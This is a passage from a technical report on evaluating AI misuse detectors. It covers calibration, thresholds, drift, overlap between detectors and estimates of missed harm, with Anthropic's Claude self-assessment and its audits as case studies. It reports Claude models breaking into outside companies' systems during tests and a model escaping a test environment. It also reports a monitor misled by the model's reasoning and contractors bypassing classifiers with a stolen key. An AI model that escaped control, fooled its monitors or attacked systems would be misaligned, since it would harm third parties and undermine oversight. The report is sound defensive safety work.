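AUC also understates the problem for a filter that can tolerate few false alarms. When Fomin raised the threshold to cut the overall false positive rate from 6.8% to 0.4%, the share of jailbreaks caught fell from 71% to 20%. These figures don't predict how much any particular filter will drift, because differences between public collections may be larger or smaller than one service's month-to-month changes.

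### Whether scores match probabilities

A detector is well calibrated if about 80% of the exchanges it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Researchers usually summarise calibration as an expected calibration error. To compute it, they group exchanges by score, find the gap between each group's average score and its share of harmful exchanges, and average the gaps.

Hu compared six general language models and four specialised detectors on about 1,400 items. All the general models were overconfident. Dividing each model's logits by a constant, called a temperature, reduced its calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. This changed no decision at the 50% mark and kept the scores in the same order, so it caught no additional harm.

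Temperature scaling does change the decisions at any other fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of 2.2. After an operator divides the logits by 2.7, the smallest temperature in Hu's study, only exchanges that originally scored above 0.997 still reach 0.9. An operator that improves calibration this way to prevent drift also has to convert its thresholds, or the scaling will itself cause drift.

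The specialised detectors were better calibrated on average, with an error of 0.13 compared with 0.205 for the general models. But accurate detectors aren't always well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate in its comparison but gave less reliable confidence estimates.

A detector can also have a low average calibration error and still fail completely on attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three prompt-injection detectors so that each flagged about 1% of one collection of harmless text, then kept those thresholds for other kinds of attack. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors gave an average probability of at least 99% that the attacks they missed were harmless, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of them.

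On one test with 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, a detector's calibration error was 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The overall error was low because attacks made up only 7% of the test. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, a detector could miss every harmful exchange with complete confidence and add only 0.0001 to its overall error. Operators therefore need to measure calibration on harmful examples separately.

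### Pinned versions and fixed test sets

Pinning means asking for a dated version of a detector instead of the newest one. According to *Moderations*, the technical reference for OpenAI's moderation service, developers can choose between omni-moderation-latest and omni-moderation-2024-09-26. Pinning prevents drift caused by detector updates but not drift from other causes. A pinned detector also falls behind new attacks, as the unchanged detector in Piet and colleagues' study did.

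A provider can also withdraw a pinned version. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that developers got six months' notice before text-moderation-007 shut down on 27 October 2025. Perspective will close altogether on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the company won't directly help users migrate. Users need to choose new thresholds for its replacement, because a score of 0.5 from another detector can mean something different. Operators that run an open model on their own machines can keep a version as long as they like.

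Before switching to a new version of a detector, an operator can run the old and new versions on a fixed test set of harmful and harmless exchanges. Because the text is identical, any lasting change in the scores must come from the detector. If the detector is a probe, the operator has to pass the text through the new protected model first. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a similar control set for public benchmarks, with every model rescored if the control scores change.

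The test can be small if it only has to show how the scores changed. Zhang and Yang propose about 200 calls for this. They recommend rejecting the new version if the scores have bunched together, rescoring everything if they have changed order, and recalibrating if they have only shifted. But 200 calls are too few to set a threshold at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the test set won't cover new attacks or new kinds of harmless traffic unless someone keeps adding them.

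### Alarms and scheduled recalibration

A score-distribution alarm compares today's scores with those from a reference period and needs no labels. One measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Pozzobon and colleagues found a distance of 0.097 between Perspective's toxicity scores from 2020 and 2023, and 0.189 for its threat scores. An alarm would immediately detect changes that large.

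An alarm based on the distance between score distributions would not catch attackers who adapt. If all 100 harmful exchanges in a million fell from a score of 1 to a score of 0, the distance would be only 0.0001. The alarm also can't distinguish a detector update from a change in traffic, so the operator has to rerun a fixed test set to find out which occurred.

Scheduled recalibration resets the threshold at regular intervals, for example to flag the same share of traffic each week. During a wave of attacks, this can make the filter miss a larger share of harmful requests. Suppose harmful requests in the worked example rise from 1,000 to 10,000 a day. The filter's flags rise from 10,800 to about 18,000, and nearly all the new ones are correct. Resetting the threshold to bring flags back to 10,800 would lower recall from 80% to about 71% in the bell-curve model. Recalibrating on harmless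 exchanges only is safer.

The number of examples that recalibration needs depends on what it adjusts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites a finding that 50 labelled examples can recover most of the calibration lost when data change. Fifty may be enough to estimate a single temperature, but they are too few to set a threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%, because at that rate a sample of 50 harmless exchanges would contain no false alarms 95% of the time.

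Retraining can also recover lost recall. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own decisions, without new human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. It worked because the jailbreaks in their data changed gradually. A completely new attack that the detector misses would enter the next round of training labelled as harmless.

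### Conformal thresholds

A conformal threshold adds a guarantee to the usual method of choosing a percentile. The operator scores n harmless exchanges and sets the threshold at the kth highest score, where

k = α(n + 1), rounded down

and α is the highest acceptable false positive rate. If a new harmless exchange comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any position among all n + 1. It therefore exceeds the threshold with probability of at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than α. With 10,000 examples and α at 0.1%, k is 10. The guarantee holds however badly calibrated the detector is, but it needs at least 999 examples, because with fewer k is zero and the filter can't flag anything.

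The guarantee is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. With any one sample of 10,000, the true false positive rate will usually be between 0.05% and 0.17%. To be 95% sure of staying below 0.1%, the operator would have to use the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. That halves the expected false positive rate and, in the bell-curve model, lowers recall from 80% to 74%.

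The guarantee also requires exchangeability: every ordering of the calibration examples and new exchanges must be equally likely. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a shift between calibration and test data voids the guarantee of its own calibration method. A detector update breaks the assumption unless the operator rescores the calibration set. If the traffic changes, the operator needs to draw a new calibration set.

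An operator could apply the same method to harmful examples to guarantee a minimum recall. That guarantee would hold only for attacks like those already collected, and attackers can change their tactics after the operator sets the threshold.

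## Comparing detectors on the same conversations: Anthropic's self-assessment

An operator can look for attacks that nobody has collected yet by running a different kind of detector over the same conversations and checking what it flags that the existing detectors missed. Anthropic has done this since June 2026, using Claude itself as the detector. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after it responds.

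### How Claude assesses a conversation

After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to consider the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation. The user sees none of this, and it isn't kept in the conversation Claude reads later.

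Self-assessment takes little extra compute because Claude has already read the conversation. As a language model reads, it computes internal numbers for every token, and the server stores them in a key-value (KV) cache. Claude can reuse this cache, so it only has to read a short instruction and write a short reply. A separate classifier can't use the cache, so it has to read the whole conversation and its own rules from the start.

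That reply is about ten tokens long and adds less than 2% to the compute Claude uses on production traffic, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news account of the work. Ten tokens can hold a few codes but not a sentence, so Claude probably writes the explanation only for some conversations. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7%, and its later cascade with a probe adds about 1%. The cascade uses less compute than self-assessment, but it checks for a few severe harms, whereas self-assessment checks for anything that may break the company's usage policy.

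The saving also depends on running self-assessment before the server discards the cache. After that, Claude has to process the conversation again, so running self-assessment on last month's traffic would take far more compute than running it live.

Claude learned the task in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Only the assessment counted towards the training error, so Claude learned to label harmful requests without learning to write them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude on six measures, including the right category of harm and a priority score close to the stronger model's. When the researchers left fraud out of the training data, Claude's recall on fraud was still at least 80%, which suggests that the skill isn't limited to the harms in its training examples.

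### What the 78% measures

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Fable 5 with a stronger prompted classifier. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations the classifier had flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones. The classifier served as a reference detector, meaning that its decisions stood in for correct labels because people can't review enough conversations by hand. The 78% therefore measures agreement with the classifier, although 凤凰网 presents it as the share of violations caught.

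Recall can be much lower or higher than that agreement rate. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the reference flags 800 of them along with 200 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000 that the reference flagged. At worst, those 780 include all 200 harmless conversations, and self-assessment also misses the 200 harmful ones that the reference missed, so its recall is 58%. At best, all 780 are harmful and self-assessment catches the 200 that the reference missed, so its recall is 98%.

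The 1% false positive rate probably relies on the same reference. If so, a harmful conversation that self-assessment catches and the reference misses counts as a false positive. In a million conversations, 200 such catches would be counted among about 10,000 apparent false positives, even though operators most want to see them.

If the reference is the model that wrote the training examples, or a similar one, the 78% partly measures how well Claude learned to copy that model. Experts could settle this by labelling a random sample of the conversations on which the two detectors disagree.

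Results from different tests aren't comparable either. At the same 1% false positive rate, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, which is strong evidence that larger models do better at this task. The 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, so the two figures probably come from different sets of conversations.

### Why 1% suits triage better than blocking

If self-assessment did have a recall of 78%, it would catch 78 of the 100 harmful exchanges in the running example of 1,000,000 and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. If each flag blocked a response, the filter would interrupt ten times as many harmless users as Anthropic's 0.1% budget allows. Mistaken blocks frustrated biologists who used Fable 5, as Anthropic had expected, but a mistaken flag that only sends a conversation to a review queue doesn't change the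 response.

Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment for triage, sorting flagged conversations so that people look at the most urgent first. Reviewers couldn't read all 10,000 flags, which would take more than 300 hours at two minutes each. Each night, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends the safety team any account with several high-priority flags in a day. If errors are independent, a customer with 20 harmless conversations a day would collect three or more flags of any priority on about one day in 1,000. A customer with 20 harmful conversations a day would collect about 16 flags a day.

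Self-assessment also performed poorly as a live block, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Unlike a silent flag, a block shows attackers that they need to try something else. Blocking would also delay every response, because the system would have to hold the finished text until Claude had assessed it.

An administrator can prevent some false alarms without changing the threshold. If a security tester has permission to attack a particular system, the administrator can add a note saying so to the instruction, and Claude then flags only attacks on other targets. The remaining false alarms can still violate privacy, since an employee may read a harmless user's private conversation. 凤凰网 describes the method in a headline as secret, round-the-clock monitoring.

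### New finds and shared blind spots

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one review, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse at a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

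Self-assessment also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. An operator can do this by having reviewers check the conversations that only one detector flagged, then adding the confirmed ones to the other detectors' training and test sets. Each round of this training makes the detectors more alike, so the operator has to measure their overlap again.

The main objection to self-assessment is that if Claude missed a problem when responding, it may miss it again when assessing the response. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a prompt that gets the model to help may also lead it to judge that nothing is wrong. A small outside classifier understands less, but it hasn't already been misled by the prompt. It is only partly isolated, though, since it usually reads the same prompt.

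A related failure occurred when Anthropic reviewed tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic, 2026). *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) reports that a monitor flagged about 50% of Claude's actions when it was given only the commands and their results, but about 1% when it was also given Claude's reasoning, which led it to treat the systems as simulated. Self-assessment can't easily hide Claude's reasoning in the same way, because everything in the cache after a passage depends on that passage. If the reasoning were deleted, the server would have to recompute what follows, which would lose much of the saving from reusing the cache.

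Research on factual questions raises a similar doubt. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence followed their true accuracy. On other subjects, it followed how consistently they gave the same answer, so a model that was consistently wrong would still be confident. The study didn't test misuse detection, and the fraud result suggests that self-assessment carries over to new subjects better than this study would imply.

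Anthropic replies that self-assessment adds a layer and doesn't replace the others. O’Shei also expects companies to combine it with independent controls. A layer can be useful even if it shares many of the others' errors, as long as it catches some harm they miss. Self-assessment has caught such harm, but those cases don't show how much it added overall or how much harm got past every layer.

### A table of what each detector catches

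Recording which detectors flag each known harmful case is a more direct way to see what each detector adds than the score correlation Anthropic reported for its probe. The table gives an invented example with three new detectors, A, B and C.

| Detectors that fired | Harmful cases, of 100 |
|---|---|
| A only | 10 |
| B only | 5 |
| C only | 15 |
| A and B | 30 |
| A and C | 5 |
| B and C | 5 |
| All three | 20 |
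| None | 10 |

The coverage of a detector, or of a group of detectors, is the set of known harmful cases that it flags. Alone, A covers 10 + 30 + 5 + 20 = 65 cases, B covers 60 and C covers 45. If a flag from any detector counts, A and B together cover 75, B and C cover 80, and A and C cover 85. The best pair is A and C, even though C is the weakest detector alone, because A and B flag 50 of the same cases.

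Together, the three detectors catch 90 cases. A detector's marginal coverage is the harm that a group catches only because that detector is in it. Removing A from the full set loses 10 cases, removing B loses 5, and removing C loses 15. If the operator had to switch one off, it should be B, even though B catches more than C on its own.

A detector's marginal coverage depends on which other detectors are in use. B adds 5 cases to A and C together, 10 to A alone and 35 to C alone. The three marginal figures for the full set add up to only 30, because at least two detectors catch each of the other 60 cases. A low marginal figure for every detector therefore doesn't mean that the operator could remove them all.

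These figures are rough because they come from 100 cases. B's measured marginal coverage is 5%, but the true value could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The combination of A and C catches ten cases that the combination of B and C misses, and misses five that B and C catches. If the two pairs were equally good, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about three times in ten.

The source of the cases can bias the comparison even more. Suppose the operator already uses A and B and collects only the harm that they flag. The collection then contains 75 cases, and A's apparent recall rises from 65% to 87%. C catches 30 of the 75, or 40%, but its marginal coverage is zero because the collection leaves out the 15 cases that only C would have caught. Any new detector would show zero marginal coverage on such a collection. A fair test needs cases from other sources, such as user reports,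 investigations or a random sample of unflagged traffic.

Anthropic's child-safety figures for January to June 2026 give a partial real-world example. Of 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from matching files against hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse material. A classifier for material that wasn't already confirmed or hashed added another 2,018, about 13% of all reports. The figures don't show how many of the 12,614 the classifier would also have caught, so they don't give the marginal coverage of hash matching.

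No choice among A, B and C can catch the last ten cases in the table at the current thresholds. Noumi and colleagues describe the same limit for security-testing tools. If no tool in a set examines a certain kind of weakness, making the tools better at what they already do won't help them find it.

### Choosing detectors within a budget

Suppose the three detectors have the following costs and false alarms. A and B share 200 false alarms, and C shares none with either.

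| Group | Harmful cases caught, of 100 | Cost, in arbitrary units | False alarms per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 6 | 400 |
| B | 60 | 2 | 300 |
| C | 45 | 3 | 700 |
| A and B | 75 | 8 | 500 |
| A and C | 85 | 9 | 1,100 |
| B and C | 80 | 5 | 1,000 |
| All three | 90 | 11 | 1,200 |

Greedy selection starts with no detectors and repeatedly adds the one with the largest marginal coverage. Ignoring cost, it takes A first, then C, because C adds 20 cases and B would add only 10, and finally B. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that if the only limit is the number of detectors, this method reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. It often comes much closer to the best.

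With a cost limit of 8, starting with A leaves room only for B, and the pair catches 75 cases. Ranking detectors by marginal coverage divided by cost works better. This puts B first, with 30 cases per unit of cost, and C second, because C adds 20 cases for 3 units while A adds 15 for 6. B and C together cost 5 and catch 80 cases, more than any other group within the limit.

Dividing by cost can also miss the best combination. With a limit of 9, the method again chooses B and C, which leaves 4 units, too few for A. The best choice is A and C, which catch 85 cases and use all 9 units.

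A limit on false alarms works the same way, except that the operator has to count overlapping false alarms only once. With a limit of 1,000 per million, the pair A and C is no longer allowed, and B and C becomes the best pair.

However, A and B raise only 500 false alarms, so they could catch more than 75 cases at lower thresholds. To compare groups at an equal number of false alarms, the operator can treat each detector at each threshold as a separate candidate and allow at most one threshold per detector.

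With three detectors at fixed thresholds there are only seven groups, so the operator can check them all. Ten detectors with ten possible thresholds each give about 26 billion groups, so the operator needs a shortcut such as greedy selection. With so many groups, much of the best one's lead on 100 cases may be due to luck, so the operator should measure its recall on cases that weren't used to choose it.

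### Weighting cases by severity

The table counts every case equally, although a missed weapons request may do far more damage than a missed insult. An operator can instead weight each case by severity and add up the weights. Suppose two of the five cases that only B catches are severe and have a weight of 10, while all other cases have a weight of 1. Removing B now loses 3 + 20 = 23 points, compared with 15 for C and 10 for A, so B goes from the least valuable detector to the most valuable. The best pair becomes B and C, with 98 points, ahead of A and B with 93 and A and C with 85.

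Two cases are enough to reverse the ranking here. Before relying on such a result, the operator should look for additional severe cases, and should set the weights before seeing which detector ranks higher under them. A simpler option is to report severe cases separately, as Anthropic did with its 94% for high-priority conversations. If a tenth of the reference's flags were high-priority, agreement on the rest would be 76%, so the overall rate of 78% would barely reflect the higher agreement on severe cases.

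The operator also has to decide what counts as one case. If each of the 100,000 violations from a single customer counted separately, any detector that flagged that customer would seem to have high recall, even if it missed every other offender. Counting customers or campaigns instead avoids this problem.

### Estimating the harm that every detector missed

In real traffic, nobody knows the last row of the table of catches, the harm that no detector flagged. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see what share is marked. This method is called capture-recapture. For two detectors, it gives

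estimated total harm = (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both

For A and B, the estimate is 65 × 60 / 50 = 78. For A and C, it is 65 × 45 / 25 = 117. The true total is 100.

The formula takes the second detector's recall on the cases the first one caught and assumes the same recall on the cases the first one missed, but in the example the two differ.

| First and second detector | Second's recall on cases the first caught | Second's recall on cases the first missed | Estimated total |
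|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 77% | 29% | 78 |
| A and C | 38% | 57% | 117 |
| B and C | 42% | 50% | 108 |

B does much better on the cases that A catches than on those that A misses. If their errors were independent, they would share 39 catches, but they share 50. This extra overlap makes the pair's recall look higher than it is, so the formula estimates that they missed only three cases when they missed 25. A and C share only 25 catches, fewer than the 29 expected if their errors were independent, so the formula estimates 32 misses when there are 15.

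Estimates from real filters are more likely to be too low, since obvious harm tends to set off every detector. But if the detectors specialise in different kinds of harm, the estimates can be far too high. An operator with only A and B couldn't tell from their counts that the estimate of 78 was too low. Adding C would show this, because the three detectors together catch 90 cases.

A third detector also makes a better formula possible:

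missed by all = (A only × B only × C only × all three) / (A and B × A and C × B and C)

where each pair in the denominator counts only the cases that the third detector missed. This gives 10 × 5 × 15 × 20 / (30 × 5 × 5) = 20 misses, for a total of 110. The formula allows any two detectors to overlap more or less than chance, but it assumes that the third detector's decision doesn't change how strongly they overlap. That isn't quite true here, since the real number of misses is 10. Small counts also make the result unstable. If six cases instead of five had set off only A and C, the estimate would fall from 20 misses to 17.

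Reviewers must remove false alarms before these formulas are used. Suppose A and C each raise 1,000 false alarms in a million exchanges, with only one in common. Without review, the estimate would be 1,065 × 1,045 / 26, or about 43,000 harmful exchanges instead of 100. Both detectors must also have scored the same complete conversations, which they won't have done if one of them blocked some partway through.

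Claude's self-assessment and its teacher model would be a poor pair for estimating the total number of harmful conversations from their overlap. Suppose the teacher catches 60 of 100 harmful conversations, and Claude catches 47 of those and three others. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 47 ≈ 64, which leaves out 36 of the 37 harmful conversations that both missed. A detector with different training that uses different evidence would be a better partner.

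Anthropic's search for break-ins during tests shows how convincing such an estimate can look. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them in the second. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

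The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four is so few that its true recall could be as low as 40%. Capture-recapture estimates 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents in total, but this doesn't show that none remain, because whenever one search finds everything that another found, the formula returns the larger search's count, no matter how many incidents both missed.

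## A search through eleven months of unfiltered traffic

Counting the cases that several detectors all catch works only for exchanges that those detectors scored. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had not acted on one large source of traffic for eleven months. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations with a different detector and found no clear misuse. This result is less reassuring the more harm that detector would have missed.

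### One setting for blocking and logging

Anthropic hires contractors through outside vendors to talk to its models and give feedback on the responses. Its *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the classifiers did not run on these feedback platforms from May 2025, when it first deployed models with such safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

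A setting meant only for internal use turned off both blocking and logging for this traffic. If it had turned off only blocking, the platforms would have been in shadow deployment, and Anthropic would have had eleven months of scores. Without those scores, the only way to find a harmful exchange was to go back to the raw transcripts.

A simple alarm that went off after a week without flags could have revealed the fault. The platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic's filter flagged 0.05% of production traffic in its shadow deployment, and at that rate the platforms would have produced about 200 flags a day. Even at a hundredth of that rate, a week with no flags would happen by chance only about once in a million weeks. The operator has to count flags separately for each source of traffic, though, because normal variation in the total can hide a source that produces none.

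A filter's recall also doesn't account for traffic that bypasses it. Harmful exchanges that never reach the filter count as misses, as with the first tier of a chain, so a filter with 95% recall catches only 76% of all harmful exchanges if a fifth of them take another route. That fifth could come through a route with very little traffic, because an attacker who knows about an unfiltered route will choose it. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer, because many vendors' background checks were weak. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms in its February risk report, and has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

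### What the scan found

Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to read every human turn and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
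| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, but a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It also said the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

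The argument from short conversations is weaker than it sounds. Contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so someone could have spread a harmful project over many short conversations, none alarming by itself. Grouping the transcripts by contractor, as OpenAI and Anthropic do when they review accounts, would be a better test.

The red-teaming transcripts leave more doubt than the 62 others. Finding no misuse in a sample of 30 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with misuse in up to about 34 of all 378. A malicious contractor would also be hardest to spot among them, because an honest red-teamer asks for the same dangerous content. Reviewers would need to check whether the requests matched the assigned task and whether the model's answers gave real help.

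Reading only the human turns also lowers recall. In OpenAI's biology tests, recall on prompts alone was about seven percentage points lower than overall recall.

### What the missing classifiers would have caught

The scan shows what Sonnet 5 flags, which may differ a lot from what the missing classifiers would have flagged. The four filter designs that Cunningham and colleagues compared flagged between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. At those rates, 133 million exchanges would produce 48,000 to 97,000 flags, 40 to 80 times as many as the scan produced.

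The comparison is rough, because one transcript can contain many exchanges and contractors may ask about different things from ordinary users. The 1,197 transcripts are also only those that Sonnet 5 rated high risk. Still, the difference suggests that the scan was much less sensitive than the live filter. Most of the filter's extra flags would probably have been false alarms, but some could have been harmful exchanges that the scan missed.

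Anthropic could find out by running the original biology classifiers over the stored transcripts. It did a similar test after Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic (2026) found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers, which were off during those evaluations, would have blocked all three of the main incidents. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. Because that test started from known incidents, it could measure recall on those three but couldn't discover others. Running the original biology classifiers over all 133 million exchanges could both measure recall on known cases and discover new ones.

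Sonnet 5 and the classifiers may miss the same harm, because they come from the same company and Kim and colleagues found that models from one company tend to make the same mistakes. An operator therefore needs another way to estimate how much harm both miss.

### Putting a limit on the misses

The Next Web's account gives no recall for the scan and mentions no review of a sample of unflagged exchanges. Either would make it much easier to judge how reliable the clean result is.

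Anthropic might be able to estimate the scan's recall from the red-teaming on the same platforms, if it knows which tasks asked contractors to seek dangerous biological content. If those tasks had produced 420 harmful transcripts and the scan had flagged 378 of them, recall on those transcripts would be 90%.

Staff read all 62 flagged transcripts from people outside red-teaming and Anthropic's own teams and found no clear misuse. If the scan has recall r and catches each harmful conversation independently, the chance that it misses all H harmful conversations is (1 − r)^H. The table gives the largest H for which this chance is at least 5%.

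| Recall of the scan | Most harmful conversations compatible with finding none |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

Even a poor detector gives a useful limit, because it is run on all the traffic. But the calculation assumes that the recall measured on red-teamers also applies to someone hiding their purpose, and that one miss doesn't make another more likely. If a single contractor sent 500 requests in wording that Sonnet 5 never recognised, the model's recall on those requests would be zero and the table would not apply.

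A random sample of the unflagged exchanges avoids any assumption about the detector. If a share p of them is harmful, the chance that n random exchanges are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on p:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If reviewers read 10,000 random exchanges and found no harm, the upper limit on the harmful share would be 0.03%, or about 40,000 of the 133 million exchanges. If they found one harmful exchange, the limit would rise to about 63,000 and the best estimate would be 13,300.

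Lowering the limit to 100 harmful exchanges would require reviewers to read a random sample of about four million and find no harm in any of them, which would take more than 130,000 hours at two minutes each. Random sampling can therefore rule out widespread misuse, but it would almost certainly miss a handful of serious cases. Reviewers must also recognise harm when they see it, which is hard when a single exchange is part of a longer project.

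### Reading more of the suspicious exchanges

In a random sample, reviewers spend nearly all their time on exchanges that are obviously harmless. If the detector gives scores, or grades such as high and medium risk, they can read a larger share of the suspicious exchanges and correct for this afterwards. The operator gives each exchange a known chance q of selection, and every harmful exchange that reviewers find counts as 1/q exchanges:

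estimated misses = sum of 1/q over the harmful exchanges found

An exchange with a 5% chance of selection thus stands for 20. In this invented example, reviewers read 10,000 of about 133 million unflagged exchanges:

| Score | Exchanges | Read | Each stands for | Harmful ones found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Middle | 3 million | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
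| Low | 130 million | 2,000 | 65,000 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 1,200 misses. Without the weights, the 11 harmful exchanges in the sample of 10,000 would give an estimate of about 146,000. If 1,200 were the true number, an ordinary random sample of the same size would most likely contain no harmful exchanges.

The weighted estimate is still imprecise because most of it comes from one exchange in the middle band, where the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 5,600. The low band is a bigger problem. Finding no harm in 2,000 exchanges there gives an upper limit of 195,000 misses, compared with 40,000 from the ordinary sample. Reading more exchanges near the threshold improves the estimate for borderline cases but weakens the limit on confident misses. Reviewers can't neglect the low band, because Biswas, and Majhi and colleagues, found many attacks with confidently low scores.

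Jerzy Neyman, who helped prove the likelihood-ratio theorem, also worked out how to divide the reading. For the most precise estimate, the number read in each band should be proportional to

(size of the band) × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of the band that is harmful. With the shares found in the example, and a guess of one in ten million for the low band, reviewers should read about 450 exchanges just below the threshold, 5,500 in the middle and 4,100 in the low band. The top band gets the fewest, although it has the highest share of harm, because it is so small.

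Anthropic uses unequal sampling when it monitors its staff's use of Claude for misbehaviour by the model. The rates Mowshowitz lists include 25% of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of some other tool use and 0.02% of all traffic, though the company doesn't apply the last rate consistently. A problem found at those rates would stand for 4, 500 and 5,000 similar ones, respectively. The monitors exclude some non-coding uses entirely, so q is zero for those uses and no weighting can make up for the missing data. Mowshowitz argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of review.

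### Traffic that the search never reads

The limits above apply only to exchanges that reviewers could have selected. Statisticians call this set the sampling frame, and a search for harm has one even if nobody writes it down.

Anthropic's search for break-ins failed at this step. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the company reviewed its own evaluations because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment. The first scan covered only transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. There were about 141,000 of them and Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for relevant material.

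In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed the set with internet access that the search had missed. That set contained the fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

Even a detector with perfect recall would have found only three of the four incidents, because the fourth was not among the 141,000 transcripts. A random sample of those transcripts would have missed it too. Anthropic's wider second search selected transcripts by signs of actual internet access. This is a better way to choose what to review because all four incidents came from environments that were supposed to have no internet access, and a list based on intended settings would leave out misconfigured environments like these.

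Records from a separate system can help check such a list. Greg Casar, a US congressman, asked Anthropic about the network logs and whether anyone had noticed unexpected outbound network traffic from the test environments before 23 July. Complete logs would show which environments contacted the internet, regardless of their settings or what Claude wrote in its transcripts.

An operator can check a safety filter in much the same way, by comparing the number of exchanges that the model's servers handled with the number that the detectors scored. On the feedback platforms, the two counts would have differed by about 400,000 on the first day. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, recommends a similar comparison and also recommends regularly sending known violations through a filter to confirm that it still works. Anthropic now uses test prompts of this kind to check outside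 clouds, and sending them to the feedback platforms would have revealed the missing filter.

An operator can send test prompts only through the routes it knows about. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Claude models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they used Mythos Preview with no biology classifiers in place to block exchanges. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. A count at the servers would include even this traffic, because every exchange with a model passes through them.

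Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for central records of all critical AI development activities, which AI would search for problems. With complete records, future searches wouldn't depend on someone remembering every platform. The public roadmap doesn't mention the feedback platforms, so it is unclear whether the records will include them.

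## Testing another configuration without enforcing it: cloud filters

Operators can also use stored traffic to see what a different filter would have done, which lets them test new settings before they affect users. Many businesses rent a language model from Amazon, Microsoft or Google and have to pick the thresholds for the filter that the cloud company supplies. All three companies let customers record detections without blocking anything, but with different restrictions.

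### What customers can set

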